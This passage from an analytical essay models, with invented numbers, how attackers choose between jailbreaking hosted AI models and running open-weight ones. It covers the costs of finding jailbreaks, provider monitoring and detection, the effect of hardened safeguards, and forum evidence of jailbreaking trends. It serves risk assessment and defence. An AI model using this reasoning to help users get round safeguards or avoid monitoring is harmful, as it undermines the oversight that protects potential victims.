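Experts also estimate how long attackers are willing to keep working. Suppose a project takes 20 days with an unguarded model and evading the safeguards adds another 40. An attacker who gives up after 30 days would have finished without the safeguards, but with them stops halfway through.

The last step is to compare the harm to be expected with the assistant and without it:

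Added risk = attempts per year × damage per success × (chance of success with the assistant − chance without it)

Clymer and colleagues count a ban as lost time, because the attacker has to find a new account. In the simpler model, a ban therefore belongs in K, and d covers only cases where someone identifies the attacker.

A world without the assistant may already contain a strong open-weight model that attackers could use instead. The formula has no separate term for this, so the experts have to allow for it when they estimate an attacker's chance of success without the assistant. If they forget, they will blame the assistant for harm that attackers could have done anyway, and give its safeguards too much credit for preventing it. Clymer and colleagues call their version a toy model with highly uncertain inputs, and the same is true of the five-term model.

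### A worked example

All the numbers in this example are invented. They describe a skilled attacker who wants money and has a good deal to lose.

| | Hosted model | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of working help (q) | 50% | 80% |
| Value of the help (V) | $100,000 | $60,000 |
| Cost (K) | $3,000 | $15,000 |
| Chance of identification (d) | 20% | 2% |
| Loss if identified (L) | $200,000 | $200,000 |
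| Value of the route | $7,000 | $29,000 |

The calculations are:

Hosted: 0.5 × $100,000 − $3,000 − 0.2 × $200,000 = $7,000

Open: 0.8 × $60,000 − $15,000 − 0.02 × $200,000 = $29,000

The costs are at least plausible. FAR.AI estimates that finding a universal jailbreak costs from about $100 on the weakest hosted model to more than $14,200 on the strongest. Renting the hardware for Kimi K3 costs about $70 an hour, so $15,000 would cover nearly nine days, with nothing left for labour. *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (2026), which examines the economics of finding software flaws, points out that open weights replace API fees with the costs of computing, engineering, maintenance and checking results. A cheap model can cost more overall than an expensive one if it produces many more false leads.

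The open model wins even though it is less capable. Its help could be worth much less than $60,000 before the attacker did better with the hosted one:

0.8 × V − $15,000 − $4,000 = $7,000, so V = $32,500

The open route therefore pays better as long as the weaker model gives more than about a third of the full value.

Most of the difference comes from the risk of identification, which costs the attacker $40,000 on the hosted route and $4,000 on the open one. The two routes are worth the same when L, the attacker's loss if identified, is about $78,000. Below that, the hosted route is worth more. If L were $50,000, for example, the hosted route would be worth $37,000 and the open route $32,000. An attacker in a country that won't arrest or extradite them may therefore reasonably prefer the hosted model, even if the provider is likely to notice.

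#### A less skilled attacker

Now suppose that the attacker has little skill, so that q falls to 0.35 on the hosted route and 0.1 on the open one. If nothing else changes, neither route pays:

Hosted: 0.35 × $100,000 − $3,000 − $40,000 = −$8,000

Open: 0.1 × $60,000 − $15,000 − $4,000 = −$13,000

But people act on the chance of identification they believe in. If this attacker thinks that d is 2% on the hosted model when it is really 20%, the hosted route seems to be worth $28,000:

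0.35 × $100,000 − $3,000 − 0.02 × $200,000 = $28,000

The attacker goes ahead, and the provider or the police still have a 20% chance of identifying them. Monitoring that users don't know about can catch such a person but can't deter them. The attackers known from chat logs seem to fit this description. Publicizing the monitoring could discourage some such attackers, but it would also warn more careful attackers to go elsewhere.

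### How the capability gap changes the choice

The example assumes that an open model does the job reasonably well. Whether it does depends on the task, and there are three possibilities.

#### An open model can already do the task

If both models do the task equally well, the open route in the example is worth $61,000 (0.8 × $100,000 − $19,000). This attacker would lose nothing if the provider made the hosted model impossible to jailbreak. Open and closed models may already be equally good at finding ordinary flaws in websites, since an open DeepSeek model did as well as any closed model in A Security's test.

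Hosted safeguards add little against a skilled attacker here, but they may still stop a beginner. A beginner with a 10% chance of getting the open model to work loses $9,000 on average by taking the open route, even when the model is fully capable. Anyone can download an open model, but most people may be unable to use a given ability until somebody packages it in an easier form.

#### Only closed models can do the task

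If the task lies between the best open model and the best closed one, the open route is worth −$19,000, because the attacker pays for it and gets nothing. The choice is then to jailbreak the closed model now or to wait for a better open one. Waiting is a real option for anyone without a deadline, but the opportunity may disappear in the meantime. A victim may repair the flaw the attacker meant to use, for example. If s is the chance that the opportunity survives each month, then:

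Value of waiting t months = sᵗ × value of the open route once it works

Suppose the open route will be worth $29,000, as in the first example, and jailbreaking now is worth $7,000. If the opportunity has a 90% chance of surviving each month, waiting six months is worth about $15,400, and the attacker should be willing to wait about 13 months. If the monthly chance is only 70%, waiting six months is worth about $3,400, and the attacker should wait no more than about four months. AISI put open models' lag in hacking at 4 to 7 months, so with these invented numbers the attacker would wait in the first case and try to jailbreak in the second.

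Defenders can make waiting for a more capable open model less attractive by fixing flaws in the meantime. An attacker gains nothing from the wait if defenders fix the flaw before an open model can exploit it.

*Who Does Withholding Delay?* treats an attacker's wait for a comparable model as random, with a different average for each kind of actor. An actor with several ways to get such a model can use whichever comes first, so the rates add. If a rival's release would take a year on average and theft would take two, the expected wait is 1 ÷ (1 + 0.5) years, or about eight months. A state agency may have several routes, while a lone amateur can only wait for somebody to publish a model.

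The preprint's baseline assumes that sophisticated attackers wait an average of about 1.05 years for a substitute and ordinary defenders wait 1.43 years. If a developer kept a model private, about 61% of the sophisticated attackers and 50% of the defenders would therefore have a substitute after a year. Almost no opportunistic attackers would have one, so releasing the weights would give them nearly the full benefit of the model. Keeping the weights private would delay opportunistic attackers the most, but it would delay defenders more than sophisticated attackers. These rates are assumed rather than measured, and if defenders could get access fast enough, they would be delayed less than sophisticated attackers.

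#### No model can do the task

Neither route helps when a task is beyond both kinds of model. An attacker who tries anyway can expect to lose $19,000 on the open route and $43,000 on the hosted one, which still carries a greater chance of being identified.

This is the best situation for a developer who wants to publish weights. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) distinguishes two kinds of safety case against misuse. One argues that the model lacks the dangerous ability, and the other that safeguards keep people from using it. Only the first works well for an open-weight model.

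However, it is hard to show that a model cannot do a task. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) cites the machine learning professor David Krueger, who told Canada's House of Commons that tests can show that a system is dangerous but not that it is safe. The paper also reports that Anthropic, after extensive testing, could not confidently rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 would help "moderately-resourced state programs" develop weapons of mass destruction. A developer may therefore wrongly believe that no model can do a task, and that mistake is much harder to correct once the weights are public.

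### What happens when providers harden hosted models

Better safeguards on hosted models should push some attackers towards open-weight ones. How much the safeguards help depends on how many attackers can switch.

In another example with invented numbers, 100 of 1,000 attackers are skilled and have only $50,000 to lose, so they prefer the hosted model. The other 900 are the beginners from the example above, who underestimate the risk. Providers then improve their safeguards, which cuts q on the hosted route from 0.5 to 0.2 for the skilled attackers and from 0.35 to 0.05 for the beginners. The hosted route is now worth $7,000 to the skilled attackers, so they switch to the open model, which is worth $32,000 to them. The beginners give up, because the hosted route now seems to be worth −$2,000 and they can't run the open model.

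| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 100 skilled attackers | 50 get help from a hosted model | 80 get help from an open model |
| 900 beginners | 315 get help from a hosted model | None try |
| Total value of the help | $36.5 million | $4.8 million |
| Attackers identified | 200 | 2 |

The total value of the help falls by 87%, almost entirely because the beginners stop. Among the skilled attackers it falls by only 4%, because more of them succeed, although the model is worth less to each. If half of the 1,000 were skilled, the total would fall by about 44%. Nobody knows the real proportions of beginners and skilled attackers, so the example can't predict the benefit of better safeguards.

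The last row shows a drawback of hardening. Before hardening, 20 of the 100 skilled attackers would be identified, but only two would be afterwards, because the rest have moved to open-weight models, where no provider can see them. If the police would have stopped some of those 20 in time, part of the benefit is lost. Leaving hosted models easy to jailbreak would avoid this loss, but it would also let the 315 beginners succeed.

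Hardening closed models prevents many more successful attacks when no open-weight model can do the task. The skilled attackers then can't switch to an open-weight model, so their 80 successes disappear until one becomes capable enough.

The calculation in the table multiplies the number of attempts by the chance of success and the size of the harm, using value to the attacker as a proxy for harm. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) proposes the same calculation for setting risk limits, then applies a single multiplier for how the developer releases the model. The multiplier is 1 for public API access, less than 1 for restricted access, and possibly more than 1 for open weights. A single multiplier is easy to use, but it would have to average over attackers whom open weights help very differently. In the example, the open model was worth $32,000 to a skilled attacker and less than nothing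 to a beginner.

Research on other kinds of crime gives some reason to expect that not everyone will switch. Guerette and Bowers (2009), in *Assessing the Extent of Crime Displacement and Diffusion of Benefits*, reviewed 102 evaluations of projects that made particular crimes harder to commit. Crime moved elsewhere in 26% of their observations, and in 27% it also fell where nobody had taken new measures. But a burglar who moves to another neighbourhood has to learn the area, while someone refused by one chatbot can open another in seconds, so people probably switch between hosted models more readily than burglars move. Moving from a hosted model to a private one takes considerably more effort.

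Defenders can also raise the price of a jailbreak. Clymer and colleagues suggest that a developer buy jailbreaks on the black market whenever the price falls to what a novice might pay, then fix the weakness. They define a novice as someone with little relevant experience and less than $30,000. FAR.AI's lower bound on the cost of finding a universal jailbreak for the best-protected models is $14,200, less than half that amount, so some novices could afford to find one, though they might lack the skill.

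### The choice by attacker type

Zhang recommends that, before testing a model, developers use six attributes to describe the attacker they have in mind. Technical skill and subject knowledge mainly affect q, because an attacker needs skill to get an answer and knowledge to tell whether it is right. Money and infrastructure determine which costs the attacker can bear. Organisation allows several people to share the work, and time determines whether the attacker can wait. Someone skilled in one field may be a beginner in another. For example, an expert programmer may remove a model's refusals in an afternoon without knowing whether its advice about biological viruses is correct.

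| Attacker | What weighs most | Likely choice |
|---|---|---|
| Individual without technical skill | Little money, low q, often a mistaken idea of d | A popular chatbot, or a small open model that someone else has modified |
| Skilled individual or small group | Able to run an open model, with much to lose | An open model, if it can do the task |
| Organised criminal business | Repeated use | An open model for routine work, a hosted one for the hardest tasks |
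| State-backed team | Plenty of money, little fear of arrest, sometimes a need for secrecy | The most capable model available, or a local one for secret work |

#### Individuals without technical skill

Many unskilled attackers could not afford either route in the example. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) describes an amateur criminal who has several days and at most $1,000 for an operation. This attacker can use a free chatbot or download a small model without refusals. Suppose the small model costs $500 to set up, has a 30% chance of giving help worth $15,000, and carries the same 2% chance of losing $200,000. The attacker would then exactly break even on average. Using a small model becomes attractive as small models improve, regardless of how the gap between the best closed and open models changes.

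The best evidence about this group comes from *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?* by Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026), who studied discussions of AI on cybercrime forums. They collected almost 98,000 threads from November 2022 to December 2025, read more than 3,000 of them closely, and later added material up to July 2026. Users at first showed much interest in "Dark AI", chatbots advertised as having no restrictions, but few reported finding them useful. From early 2024, most discussion moved to jailbreaking mainstream models. By the end of that year, many users were frustrated because jailbreaks had become hard to find and usually stopped working within days. Some then turned to open models on their own computers, although these were slower and weaker and needed better hardware.

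The model predicts this order. As q fell and K rose on the hosted route, people began to look at the open-weight route and found that it gave them less. Hughes and colleagues conclude that safeguards do hinder beginners, which they admit is surprising in a paper so critical of claims about AI. Forum posts are an imperfect guide, since successful criminals have little reason to describe their methods in public.

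#### Skilled individuals and small groups

The attacker in the first worked example belongs to this group, and the open model is the better choice for them unless they have little to lose. Few such cases are on the public record, but most would probably never appear there.

A skilled person who publishes a modified copy raises q and lowers K for everyone with suitable hardware. Few people have suitable hardware for the largest open models, and *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) attributes the risk from these models mainly to well-resourced actors.

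#### Organised criminal businesses

A business can spread the $15,000 cost of the open model over many jobs. Over ten jobs, that cost is $1,500 per job, and the open route is worth $42,500 per job instead of $29,000. Repeated use makes the hosted route worse because each job adds another chance of being identified. If that chance is 20% per job, the chance of being identified at least once in ten jobs is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%. At 2% per job, it is about 18%.

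Most known criminal businesses used hosted models, although these numbers imply that they should have moved to open models for everything those models can do. The bias in the record may explain part of this, as may stolen keys, which can lower both K and d. Many of these criminals also work from countries where they are unlikely to face arrest, so L may be small. Much of what they ask for is ordinary programming, which no safeguard would block. Hughes and colleagues found that forum users widely adopted Claude for such work from January 2026. When a request looks harmless, q on the hosted route is close to 1 and the attacker does not need a jailbreak.

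#### State-backed teams

The espionage group GTG-1002 lost its accounts, but Anthropic reported no arrests. If L is zero, the hosted route in the example is worth $47,000 and the open-weight route $33,000. A team that expects no penalty beyond losing some accounts has good reason to use the strongest model it can access.

For other state work, being identified does serious damage even if nobody goes to prison, because it exposes the operation and its targets. A local model then has the advantage, as it did for the surveillance system in Mali. A state can also wait, and it has more ways than other attackers to get a substitute for a hosted model.

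A weakness of these explanations is that L is unknown for every group in the record, so it is easy to pick a value afterwards that makes the model fit. A fair test would estimate the five terms first and then predict what attackers do, for instance after a provider tightens its safeguards. Hughes and colleagues found sellers who charged for sexual images that mainstream models refuse to make, and propose tracking such prices over time as a sign of how well safeguards work. This could help with the test, because a rising price would mean that K is rising for people who can't get past the safeguards themselves.

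### The objection that attackers do not calculate

Few attackers choose a route by multiplying probabilities, and the formula leaves out motives such as convenience and belonging. Attackers may simply use whatever is on their phone or whatever their friends use. Boko Haram's units used the same popular chatbots as everyone else. Hughes and colleagues found that low-skilled users on the forums preferred ready-made scripts to anything an AI system could write for them, and that newcomers valued company and a sense of belonging as much as knowledge.

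Becker anticipated part of this complaint. He wrote that his approach does not assume "perfect knowledge, lightning-fast calculation" or the other caricatures of economic theory. It assumes only that fewer people do something when it becomes harder or riskier. The forum users noticed, without any calculation, that their jailbreaks had stopped working. Convenience also fits into the economic model, because K includes the effort of learning to run a local model.

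That reply can go too far, because if every habit counts as a hidden cost, the model fits any behaviour and predicts nothing. The model is better at predicting which way people will shift when something changes than what any one person will do. It is least useful for someone in a crisis, who may not care about L. A person who expects to die in an attack has little to lose from being identified, so the threat of punishment won't deter them. Monitoring such people is useful only if it leads someone to intervene in time.

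Where the objection is right, it strengthens the case for safeguards on hosted models. People who use what is at hand will not move to an open model when a chatbot refuses them, so the attackers who calculate least are also the least likely to switch when hosted models are hardened. That holds only as long as the models at hand are well protected. If ordinary websites that offer modified open models become popular, people could end up using an unrestricted model out of habit too.
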